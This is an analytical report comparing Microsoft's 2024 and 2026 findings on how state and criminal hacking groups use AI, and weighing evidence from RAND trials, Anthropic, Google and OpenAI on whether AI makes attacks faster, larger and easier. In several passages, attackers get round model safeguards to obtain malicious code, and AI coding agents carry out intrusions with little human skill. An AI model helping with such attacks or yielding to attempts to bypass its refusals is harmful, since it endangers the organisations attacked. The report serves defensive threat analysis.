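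Even a perfect deepfake detector would miss a worker who shows his own face and a forged licence, or an American paid to appear in his place. Visual flaws, like emojis in AI-written code, are useful clues when they appear, but employers should rely mainly on checks that would work even if the video were flawless.

### Advice from a company that sells security products

Of the 18 main bullet points in the March report's recommendations, 16 name a Microsoft product or feature. The other two are about multi-factor authentication and FaceForensics++. Existing customers need to know which settings to change, but the list is also marketing. In a post about Microsoft's paid Defender Experts service, Agarwal and Jamodkar describe how the service protected more than 40 organisations from Jasper Sleet, and quote a remark apparently from a customer: "You guys just signed next year's renewal with this".

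The American government's cybersecurity agency gave more general advice in an alert about ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and similar frameworks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November, tells organisations to:

- make fewer systems reachable from the internet
- install security updates promptly, starting with the most dangerous flaws
- adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication
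- give each account only the permissions it needs.

A hospital could follow all of this without buying from any particular vendor. CISA had responded to many incidents involving such frameworks, but found that they don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. The frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more ways in, so attackers are more likely to find a weakness they might once have overlooked.

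The biggest difference is that Microsoft's March list doesn't mention software updates. In its November summary, Microsoft wrote that the AI-run intrusions it had seen consistently began with internet-facing services running software with known flaws. Updates would have closed many of those routes. Companies also have to install them quickly, because attackers can see from each update where the flaw was, and AI helps them work out how to exploit it. The March report was mostly about deception and stolen access, which makes the omission easier to understand, but a company that followed only its list would have been badly prepared for ARTEX.

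Other governments' advice is closer to CISA's. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement on AI. *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a summary by the British IT provider ramsac, lists the statement's priorities as exposing fewer systems, updating faster, controlling access more tightly, retiring old systems and rehearsing for an attack. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* that officials and executives still considered simple attacks far more consequential than anything AI was doing. Use of ARTEX grew considerably after that, but this mostly made the same basic measures more urgent.

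### What AI companies can do, and where it stops working

Companies that run models can close attackers' accounts, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Microsoft published principles for such cases in 2024 and has also suspended email accounts that fake workers created. These measures work better when companies share information, because an attacker banned by one can otherwise move to a competitor. Cursor's maker tried to prevent this by contacting other model providers about the North Korean user it had blocked.

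None of this stops an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. In November, Microsoft estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. If that gap persists, closing accounts can keep the newest abilities from a determined attacker for about seven months. It gives much less protection against easier tasks, such as sorting stolen mail or writing a believable CV, which don't require a leading model.

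Attackers who use open-weight models don't always run them on their own machines, though. Large models need expensive hardware, so paying a hosting company is often easier. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, relied on Hugging Face to reach Qwen, and Hugging Face could have cut it off. This only works if the host looks for abuse and acts on it, and attackers can choose a host that doesn't.

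## How the findings changed from February 2024 to October 2026

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint findings on how hacking groups used language models, and they were already closing attackers' accounts. Microsoft's post of 14 February described five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's services. Microsoft returned to the subject in its March 2026 report and the October follow-up, so its findings can be compared at three points over 32 months. The comparison needs care because Microsoft also changed which groups it wrote about and what evidence it used.

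### How the companies found the accounts

Microsoft started with attackers it already knew. At the time it tracked more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware groups, and kept records of the servers and online identities they used. It passed information about activity from this infrastructure to OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its own services. For example, if Microsoft knows that a Russian group sends phishing emails from a particular server, and someone also uses ChatGPT from that server, OpenAI can find the account and see what its owner has been asking.

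This method gives fairly good evidence of who was behind an account, but it misses groups that Microsoft doesn't know, known groups that use a new connection for their chatbot, and anyone who uses another company's model. Neither company said how many accounts it had found, and Microsoft called the five groups a sample chosen to illustrate behaviour that defenders should track. The study therefore can't show how many of the 300 groups were using AI.

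In an Associated Press report, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, Bajak (2024) wrote that Iran and North Korea were the main users of AI, and that Russia and China used it less. Microsoft's post contains no such ranking, and its sample of five groups, two of them Chinese, could not support one.

### What the five groups asked for

Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and Microsoft thought these questions might relate to the war in Ukraine. The group also asked for help with basic scripts, such as ones for handling files. Microsoft wrote that it behaved like an adversary exploring what a new technology could do.

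The North Korean group Emerald Sleet was posing as universities and charities and writing to experts on North Korea, hoping they would reply with their views on foreign policy. The group used language models to find suitable experts and think tanks, draft messages probably meant for phishing, and understand publicly known software flaws.

Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, also had models write phishing emails. One was disguised as a message from an international development agency. Another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website about feminism that the attackers had built. The group also asked for ordinary code and for help switching off antivirus software.

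Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group with a wide range of targets, used the models for research, scripts and translation. It also asked about advanced commands and deeper access to systems, which an attacker normally needs after a break-in.

The other Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, had previously targeted American defence contractors. It mostly used the models as a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people and other hacking groups. It also used them to translate technical papers and correct errors in its code. The model refused its requests for code that looked malicious.

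The two companies described some of this differently. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), Crimson Sandstorm was researching common ways for malware to evade detection. Microsoft wrote that the group had tried to get help developing code to evade detection, which is more serious than reading about it. Neither company published the requests. OpenAI had an obvious reason to choose the milder description, but Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so it had little to gain by making OpenAI's models look dangerous.

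Microsoft had security products to sell, however. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran whom Bajak interviewed, asked why the company didn't build more secure models instead of selling tools for a problem it was helping to create.

### Nine categories, four of them without a named group

Microsoft sorted attackers' use of language models into nine categories and was working with MITRE to add them to its public catalogues of attack methods. It also labelled what each of the five groups had done. Putting the labels next to the categories shows how much of the list came from these groups:

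| Category of use | Groups with this label in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Research on targets and technology | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
| Writing and improving scripts | All five |
| Deceptive messages and translation | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| Understanding software flaws | Emerald Sleet |
| Avoiding detection | Crimson Sandstorm |
| Developing programs, including malware | None |
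| Creating and refining payloads, the harmful part of an attack | None |
| Getting around security features such as two-factor authentication | None |
| Modifying tools and planning operations | None |

Microsoft linked no group to four of the nine categories in its list. It explained that the list also covered "other potential misuse of AI", so the list was partly a forecast. The list also omits two labels that Microsoft gave the Chinese groups, one for advanced commands and one for technical translation. Nine is therefore not the number of ways Microsoft had seen attackers use AI.

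The list was quite a good forecast. By March 2026, Microsoft had identified Coral Sleet as a group that used AI to develop malware, create payloads and modify its tools, but Microsoft had still not named any group that used AI to get around two-factor authentication.

### The verdict and the four principles

Microsoft concluded that it and OpenAI had not yet seen "particularly novel or unique" attacks or abuse resulting from AI. They also had not found any significant attack that used the models they monitored closely. Microsoft said attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool".

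OpenAI added that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public, non-AI tools. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion in earlier tests with outside security experts. But the finding covered only GPT-4, which much stronger models had replaced by 2026.

The companies disabled every account they had linked to the five groups. Microsoft also announced four principles for future cases, which cover state hacking groups, organised propaganda operations and the criminal syndicates it tracks:

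- If Microsoft finds such a group using its AI services, it will disrupt the group's activity, for example by closing accounts or limiting access.
- If the group is using another company's AI, Microsoft will notify that company and share the relevant data.
- Microsoft will regularly exchange information with other organisations about attackers' use of AI.
- Microsoft will tell the public what it has found and done, "as appropriate".

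Microsoft's promise to inform the public is the easiest for an outsider to check. The company said it would report the "nature and extent" of the AI use it detected in its own systems. The March 2026 report describes the nature of attackers' AI use at length but gives almost no information about its extent. Its only count is of thousands of disrupted accounts linked to fraudulent IT work, and Microsoft doesn't say whether any of these were accounts with AI services. The promise includes the words "as appropriate", which let Microsoft decide what to publish, so the company hasn't broken it. But readers still can't tell whether AI misuse on Microsoft's services has grown.

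### 2024 and 2026 side by side

| | February 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Use of OpenAI's services by groups that Microsoft already tracked | Malware code, CVs and photos; other companies' public reports; many observations without a stated source |
| Countries | Russia, North Korea, Iran and China | North Korea |
| Groups named as users of AI | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon | Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet, Sapphire Sleet, Emerald Sleet |
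| Main tasks | Research, basic scripts, translation, drafts of phishing messages | The same tasks, plus false identities, malware development, websites and servers, and sorting stolen data |
| Human role | People asked questions and decided what to do with the answers | People controlled objectives, targeting and deployment, with early experiments in agentic AI |
| Verdict | Nothing "particularly novel or unique" | A "force multiplier" throughout the attack lifecycle, but no fundamentally new behaviour after a break-in |

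The drop from four countries to one almost certainly reflects a change in reporting. Forest Blizzard used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine in 2025, between the two reports. In SecureWorld's coverage of the March report, an outside specialist, Vincenzo Iozzo of the security company SlashID, brought up that malware under its other name, LameHug. Anthropic had also reported a Chinese espionage campaign that used its Claude model. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft itself named Chinese groups among the users of ARTEX in late November 2026. Microsoft doesn't say what became of Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon after they lost their accounts.

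The kind of evidence also affects how advanced attackers appear. Records of chatbot use show what people asked, but often not what they did with the answer. Salmon Typhoon looked tentative in 2024 partly because a curious group and one preparing an attack could make much the same request to translate a technical paper. In 2026, Microsoft more often had the finished product, such as working malware or the CVs of people who had applied for jobs. Some of the apparent shift from exploring AI to relying on it would therefore have shown up even if attackers hadn't changed.

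Jasper Sleet, the main example in 2026, doesn't appear in the 2024 study, but at least some of its workers were probably using chatbots within a few months of that study, if not before. Microsoft wrote in its 2025 post on the group that it had seen North Korean IT workers using AI since 2024, and the FBI's list from May 2024 mentions helpers who bought access to AI models. The workers did much of their work through ordinary job sites and email accounts, so a search that began with known hacking infrastructure could easily have missed them.

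### Where attackers did change

Coral Sleet is better evidence of a real change, because Vlad H. had watched the group for years before he described on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast how it had suddenly sped up. He may have started looking harder for signs of AI during that time, but this wouldn't explain why the group was also carrying out more attacks and trying methods it had never used.

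The tools had also changed. Vlad recalled that early models could complete a line of code, but it was "really difficult" to get one to write a whole program without errors. In the 2024 study, all five groups used the models for questions, text or pieces of code, and none used agents. Coral Sleet's use of agentic tools to set up servers and test malware was new, because attackers could hardly have worked that way two years earlier.

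Attackers' success against safeguards is harder to compare. In 2024 a model refused to write malicious code for Salmon Typhoon, and in 2026 Microsoft reported that Coral Sleet had got around a model's safeguards and obtained such code. The groups were different and the models probably were too, so these cases don't establish that attackers had become better at getting around safeguards. Microsoft gives no refusal rate for either year.

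Microsoft's assessment of how widely attackers had adopted AI changed much more than its assessment of how new their techniques were. In 2024 it described Charcoal Typhoon's use of AI as "limited exploration", but in March 2026 Greg Schlomer told the podcast that North Korean groups were "pretty far beyond an experiment". Microsoft found no novel techniques in 2024, and in 2026 it still wrote that AI sped up existing work after a break-in. These statements are consistent if attackers were using AI for far more of their work while still relying on familiar methods.

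### The example that Microsoft used twice

One of the March report's examples was already more than two years old. In the passage on reconnaissance, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had observed Emerald Sleet using language models to research publicly reported software flaws, such as CVE-2022-30190, a flaw in a Windows support tool. The CVE number identifies the flaw in a public catalogue and includes the year, 2022.

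The 2024 study describes the same group, the same flaw and the same partnership with OpenAI, and differs only in also giving the flaw's nickname, Follina. The March report doesn't date the example and puts it directly after a present-tense sentence about what threat actors do. A reader who didn't know the earlier study would naturally assume the example was recent.

An old case can explain a technique, but this one is the March report's only named example of research on software flaws. The report therefore offers no evidence that any particular group had used AI in this way since February 2024.

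Schlomer's answer on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast suggests that Microsoft may not have had a newer North Korean case. The host, Sherrod DeGrippo, had just mentioned a North Korean group that combined two browser flaws in an attack, and she asked whether the country's hackers were using AI for vulnerability research. Schlomer replied, "I don't know that we've seen that specifically". He probably meant the search for unknown flaws, which is much harder than reading about a published flaw, as Emerald Sleet had done. If so, he didn't contradict the report, but the Emerald Sleet example then shows only that the group looked up a well-known flaw.

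Most press coverage avoided the mistake of treating the example as new, in some cases by leaving it out. But Apostol (2026), in *AI Agents Now Utilized in Cyberattack Infrastructure Management*, wrote on 9 March that Emerald Sleet had been seen researching the flaw "last month". That would have been February 2026, the right month but the wrong year, so Apostol may have misread the date on the earlier post.

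VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack* listed research on software flaws among attackers' current uses of AI, without naming Emerald Sleet or giving a date. This follows Microsoft's wording, but it presents an old case as a general statement that readers can't check. CyberScoop named only the other three North Korean groups, and SecureWorld named only Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet. Of these four articles, only Apostol's gives a wrong date.

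### The October 2026 ranking

On 29 October 2026, Microsoft published its follow-up on how far North Korean groups had adopted AI. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft placed the most active groups on a four-stage scale and judged that adoption was high overall. The scale runs from "emerging", where a group is still experimenting, to "operationalized", where AI is part of its whole workflow.

| Stage, from highest to lowest | Groups | Activity that Microsoft described |
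|---|---|---|
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Fake recruiters; malware hidden in private GitHub projects; false job applicants |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Fake telecoms companies; phishing lures made in bulk; use of ARTEX; improved malware |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Emerging | None | |

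Microsoft hadn't published an earlier ranking on the same scale, so this one isn't enough to show rapid progress since March. Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet may not have advanced at all. In March, Microsoft wrote that Jasper Sleet used AI across the attack lifecycle and that Coral Sleet had a "fully AI-enabled workflow", which is more or less the definition of the top stage.

Sapphire Sleet seems to have changed more. In March, Microsoft mentioned the group once, for research behind false personas. In October, Microsoft reported that the group had "likely" used AI in an August attack involving malware written in the programming language Rust. The malware compiled some of its code while running, most likely to avoid detection, and was a marked improvement on the group's earlier tools. AI could explain that improvement, but so could a talented new programmer, and Microsoft did not rule that out.

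Other entries rest on similar judgements. Diamond Sleet had targeted oil and gas companies for the first time since 2023 and created fake telecoms companies with tailored personas. A new target isn't evidence of AI use, and people created fake companies long before chatbots existed. Microsoft may have had stronger evidence for the group's place in the ranking, such as records of how the group made the personas. Microsoft also wrote that AI coding tools, including Cursor, had likely helped several groups write, correct and disguise their code.

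A group's stage shows how much of its work involves AI, but not how independently the AI acts. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet had begun using ARTEX's agents, yet Microsoft placed them below Jasper Sleet, whose workers mostly use AI for CVs, emails and code. Timing may also partly explain their lower placement, because Microsoft first saw the two groups use ARTEX in late October, days before it published the ranking. Microsoft still considered all the North Korean operations human-directed.

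Emerald Sleet was the only North Korean group in the 2024 study, so it has the longest public record of using language models. Surprisingly, by October 2026 it was at a lower stage than every other group in the ranking. Schlomer said in March that the group had followed much the same approach for nearly a decade, writing to officials and policy experts to send them malware or get information from them. A group with such a settled method can start using AI for its emails early and then find little reason to change anything else.

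### Jade Sleet moved faster than expected

Jade Sleet is the most useful entry for judging how well Microsoft's analysts anticipated how attackers' use of AI would change. In March, Schlomer thought Jade Sleet and Citrine Sleet were probably too bureaucratic to start "playing with AI immediately". Less than eight months later, Microsoft put Jade Sleet in the top stage.

The main public evidence for that position is a recruiting campaign that began less than three months after the podcast. Between 8 and 12 June 2026, the group posed as a company that used AI to investigate cryptocurrency transactions. Its fake recruiters approached people working in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain (the technology behind cryptocurrencies) and recruitment. The group then did the same with two more front companies. Each company had its own web domains and social media profiles, and the recruiters seemed to know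 the industry.

IntelFusions is inconsistent about how quickly the three fake companies appeared. Its article first places all three in one week in June, but later dates only the first and says the other two followed. The timing matters because three in five days would be much more impressive than three in a month.

Microsoft inferred from the campaign's speed and breadth that Jade Sleet was using generative AI to learn about its targets and contact more of them. That is plausible, since a group can use a model to research an unfamiliar industry and draft a hundred different messages in an afternoon. But the dates show only when the group approached people, so it could have built all three companies by hand in May and launched them one after another in June. The domains' registration dates would help show which happened, but IntelFusions doesn't give them.

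If Microsoft ranked Jade Sleet correctly, Schlomer was right at most about the order in which groups adopted AI. Microsoft had reported nothing about Jade Sleet's use of AI by March, so the group may well have started later than Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet. But if he meant that bureaucracy would hold the group back for long, he would have been wrong. Jade Sleet may also have already been using AI in March without Microsoft noticing. Schlomer himself said the research was at an early stage.

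Bureaucracy may delay a group's first experiments without slowing its later progress. Each Jasper Sleet cell chooses its own tools, so a good idea can take a while to spread between cells. A more centralised group may need months to approve a tool, but its leaders can then tell everybody to use it. There is no direct evidence that this happened in Jade Sleet, but it would explain how a group could start late and still reach the top stage by October.

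On the podcast, Vlad raised a slightly different possibility, that experienced malware authors would resist AI out of pride in skills they had spent years learning, as some ordinary programmers do. Jade Sleet's campaign doesn't test this idea because it involved recruiters and fake companies, and a programmer who refuses to use AI for his own code may not object to a colleague using it to write LinkedIn messages. Citrine Sleet would have been another test of Schlomer's view, but it isn't among the eight groups that IntelFusions lists.

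## Speed, scale and skill: how well the evidence supports the three claims

Microsoft also claims that AI makes attacks faster, more numerous and easier to carry out. Its March report says that AI lets attackers craft lures and personas at "unprecedented speed and volume", and that it "reduces the technical barrier for less sophisticated actors". A group can use AI throughout its work, as Microsoft thinks Jasper Sleet does, without any of these effects.

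All three claims are comparisons. "Faster", for example, means faster than the same attackers would have been without AI. Microsoft's March report doesn't include the data needed to make these comparisons, since it gives no attack counts, timings or group of attackers who work without AI.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a bakery buys a new oven and sells twice as many loaves the next year. The oven may be the reason, or the other bakery on the street may have closed. To find out, the owner would need to know how many loaves the old oven could bake in a day, or how similar bakeries without a new oven did that year.

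For speed, the equivalent would be how long attackers take to complete the same step in many attacks, some with AI and some without. For scale, it would be the number of attacks or victims per attacker, counted the same way each year. Skill is the easiest to test, because researchers can build a practice network, give AI to a random half of a group of beginners and compare how many in each half break in.

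### Speed: from days to minutes

Microsoft wrote in its 2026 Digital Defense Report, dated 1 October, that AI had cut from days to minutes the time attackers need to find passwords, move through a network and copy data out, according to Coker (2026) in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*.

But "days to minutes" is only a description. Coker's article gives no average time or number of attacks, so the phrase could refer to typical attacks or only to the fastest. Two Microsoft executives use it even more loosely in the report's opening statement, writing that AI has compressed "the security cycle", which seems to include defenders' work too.

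Some attacks were that fast. At the internet provider that Microsoft didn't name, the intruders were searching subscriber records about seven minutes after the first recovered command. But Storm-0940, which also used agents, took up to three hours to go from choosing an organisation to gaining privileged access.

The evidence on speed may also be circular. Analysts rarely see an attacker's prompts, so they infer AI use partly from speed. Microsoft, for example, treated a quick cycle of failure and correction as a sign of AI in the Linux intrusions. AI-assisted attacks identified this way will look fast on average, even if many slower attackers also use AI.

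Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know who had AI. The best one is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a trial that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers gave hacking challenges to 157 people and let half of them use leading chatbots from 2025. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and people with technical backgrounds 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain both. The comparison may also understate the benefit because it covers only people who finished. If AI helped some weak participants finish who otherwise would not have, their slow times would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

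A contest run by the training company Hack The Box supports the same conclusion. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI solved challenges faster, though the top human team solved more of them.

AI therefore very probably speeds up individual steps, and agents can save far more time than the chatbots in RAND's trial. Nobody has published figures showing how much faster the average real attack has become.

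### Scale: what the incident figures show

The Digital Defense Report has firmer numbers on how attackers get in. Microsoft compares the year to June 2026 with the year before, and Coker gives these shares of incidents:

| Way in | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7% | 23% |
| Exploiting public-facing applications | 15% | 24% |
| Other social engineering | 15% | 7% |

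A public-facing application is software that anyone can reach over the internet, such as a company's login page. Social engineering means tricking people into giving access. Coker describes the last row as social engineering "overall", but its 7% must exclude phishing, which alone accounts for 23%.

Phishing's share of incidents more than tripled, and Coker thinks generative AI is likely part of the reason. But if the categories don't overlap, phishing and other social engineering together rose only from 22% to 30%. Some of the rise in phishing may have come from attackers switching from other kinds of deception, or from Microsoft's analysts classifying some incidents differently.

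The figures are also shares, and a share can rise while the number of attacks falls. If Microsoft investigated 1,000 incidents in the first year and 300 in the second, phishing would have gone from 70 cases to 69. The example is extreme, but the percentages alone don't rule it out. Phishing's share would also rise at a company that got better at blocking stolen passwords, even if it received no more phishing emails than before.

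The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. By 2024, models in one experiment could already write phishing emails as well as human experts, for a few cents each. If cheap, well-written lures were the main cause, phishing should have been more common than 7% in the earlier year. Attackers may have needed time to adopt the tools, but they were also renting phishing services such as Tycoon2FA, which are another possible explanation.

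Microsoft itself attributes much of the change to criminal markets. In the introduction to its Digital Defense Report, it writes that networks of specialised criminals have already lowered barriers to entry and let attacks spread around the world, and that AI is "likely to compound this trend". Microsoft would probably have made a stronger claim if it thought AI was the main cause.

#### More flaws and slower repairs

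The rise in attacks on public-facing applications has independent support. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), from the American telephone company Verizon, reports that 31% of the breaches in the company's annual study began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. Software flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years.

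Coker suggests that attackers' use of AI to find flaws is a likely reason for Microsoft's figure. Verizon's study offers two others. Companies took 11 days longer than the year before to install a typical update, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, and faced 50% more critical flaws, according to theCUBE Research's *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response*.

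Together these could have a large effect. A company that had ten critical flaws a year and left each one open for 30 days would give attackers 300 days' worth of openings. With fifteen flaws open for 41 days each, it would give them 615. Attackers could then break in twice as often without improving. AI may still be an indirect cause, since researchers use it to find flaws and every discovery adds to the repair work, but that is different from criminals using AI to attack more companies.

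Verizon thought AI mainly automated and scaled up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, according to NewsTimes' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026). But Verizon added that this assessment might already be out of date because AI was advancing so rapidly.

#### An 89% increase in what?

NewsTimes also quotes CrowdStrike's figure that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. That number could rise because more groups adopted AI, even if AI had no effect on the scale of attacks. Suppose there are 100 hacking groups and each carries out ten attacks a year. If ten groups use AI one year and nineteen the next, attacks by AI-enabled groups rise by 90%, although the total hasn't changed. CrowdStrike's figure would be much stronger evidence if it covered the same groups in both years and compared them with groups that hadn't adopted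 AI.

The evidence for scale is stronger for single operations than for incidents as a whole. AI clearly reduces the effort needed for each extra attempt, whether that is a tailored email or an agent's attack on another company's login page, so attackers very likely make more attempts. But in the overall incident figures, this effect can't be separated from everything else that changed that year.

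### Skill: what happens when beginners try

RAND's trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, is the most direct test of whether AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks. Participants had to complete three chains of tasks, each representing a full attack, and had up to eight hours for the harder ones.

AI made little difference to who succeeded. Completion rates on the easiest chain were higher with AI than without it, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that novices benefit more. The groups were small. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 had AI and 39 didn't, so 18 points would be a difference of about seven people.

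Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. This shows that chatbots from 2025 didn't turn beginners into capable attackers in a day, but it can't show whether AI helped them get closer to finishing.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers think it gave them basic knowledge or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts.

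#### The same challenges, this time with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to an AI agent, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour and the full set for less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking into their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

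The trial measured how much a chatbot helps a person attack a computer, while the second study shows that by April 2026 the person hardly had to contribute, so a beginner no longer had to understand a chatbot's explanation of a flaw.

The second study has limitations. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves and didn't test whether novices could do the same, though installing a program is much easier than learning to hack. In one case, a model's task was easier because it used progress that a different model had left on the same system. The practice systems also had known weaknesses and no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders because the existing tests have become too easy.

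Models have improved considerably since then. The AI Security Institute measures the length of the longest task a model can reliably complete, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is almost a sixfold increase in a year, and later models exceeded the projection. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the institute's most difficult simulated network.

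#### Do experts gain more than beginners?

Hack The Box's contest suggests that AI may widen the gap between strong and weak hackers. Teams had 72 hours to solve 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without them attempted at least one. The AI teams completed significantly more challenges overall. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, but less skilled teams had weaker results, according to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026).

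This seems to contradict RAND's hint that novices benefit more. The contest had far more participants, but teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, a weak team might have entered the AI category because it expected AI to do everything.

Both results can also be right. An agent may let a beginner solve a standard problem, but it may still take an expert to notice when the agent has gone wrong and know what to try instead. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign had that difficulty. They got into hundreds of firewalls but gave up on well-defended networks.

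*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a much smaller study, fits this explanation. It compares contest entrants with one of the researchers, an engineer who had never done any hacking and used an AI framework. The engineer solved four of five challenges, including one that only half of the entrants had solved, but failed the fifth, as did three of the four entrants in the comparison. One person is too few to prove anything about beginners in general, and this engineer already knew a lot about computers.

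AI can also help untrained defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts became significantly better at spotting intrusions in network data when they worked with a language model. Lowering the skill barrier therefore doesn't automatically favour attackers, although a criminal can start using AI immediately, while a company first has to hire or train someone.

#### Beginners in real attacks

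Fadilpašić (June 2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that an inexperienced attacker had breached 14 companies with two AI coding agents. The attacker gave vague instructions and the agents did most of the work. He also left serious holes in his own security that a professional would probably have avoided.

Cases like this show that results from practice networks carry over to at least some real companies. A beginner with an agent can break in, but these cases also suggest that the agent may not hide the evidence unless asked, and a beginner may not think to ask.

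Microsoft's March report offered little support for the claim about skill, and RAND's trial, which had just ended, would have supported it only weakly. By December the skill claim was the best supported of the three, because agents could do work that beginners had previously failed to learn.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Other companies' reports from 2026 mostly agree with Microsoft's. Anthropic's is the most useful for comparison because it contains numbers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches their activity to MITRE's catalogue.

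Together, the accounts used AI for all 14 stages in the catalogue at the time, which supports Microsoft's claim that attackers use AI throughout the attack lifecycle, but their use was uneven. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network, so attackers who used AI at every stage were evidently rare.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the person's apparent threat, how much the model helped and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The 832 accounts include only those with enough detail to analyse, so they can't be used to measure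 how quickly the total number of attackers was growing.

Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), makes the trend sound clearer than the full analysis does. According to the summary, attackers' use of AI shifted from getting into systems towards work inside them. In the full analysis, Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift" and add that the concentration of AI use in the early stages stayed stable all year.

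The summary includes one figure about skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI does the difficult parts for people who couldn't do them themselves. But these are techniques people used Claude for, and a beginner can ask for as many things as an expert. The comparison would mean more if Anthropic also knew how many of the techniques had worked.

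Microsoft said it hadn't seen large-scale use of agentic AI, but about 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's data, or roughly 670, had used Claude Code, which plans, runs and corrects its own work. Many of the account holders may have used it only to write malware, not to carry out attacks. Even so, attackers were using agentic tools far more widely than Microsoft could see from outside.

#### Google's changing description

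Google Threat Intelligence Group published four reports between February and November, each more strongly worded than the last. In February it described "productivity gains" in research, deception and malware development, but had seen no breakthrough that changed the overall threat. By May it described AI's "industrial-scale application".

That month Google also announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that has no fix yet. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thought its own discovery may have prevented that. This goes further than anything in Microsoft's March report, whose example of AI research on flaws involved one that was already public.

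In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported Google's view that criminals and state groups were using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them. In November, Google described attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. This matches what Microsoft found about ARTEX in the same month.

#### OpenAI's separate headings

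Several of OpenAI's reports from the second half of 2026 dealt with propaganda and fraud rather than break-ins, so they offer little evidence about Microsoft's technical claims. Their format is worth copying, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has separate headings for what the operators did with AI, what they did without it and what effect they had. It concludes that the campaign probably reached few people despite being elaborate.

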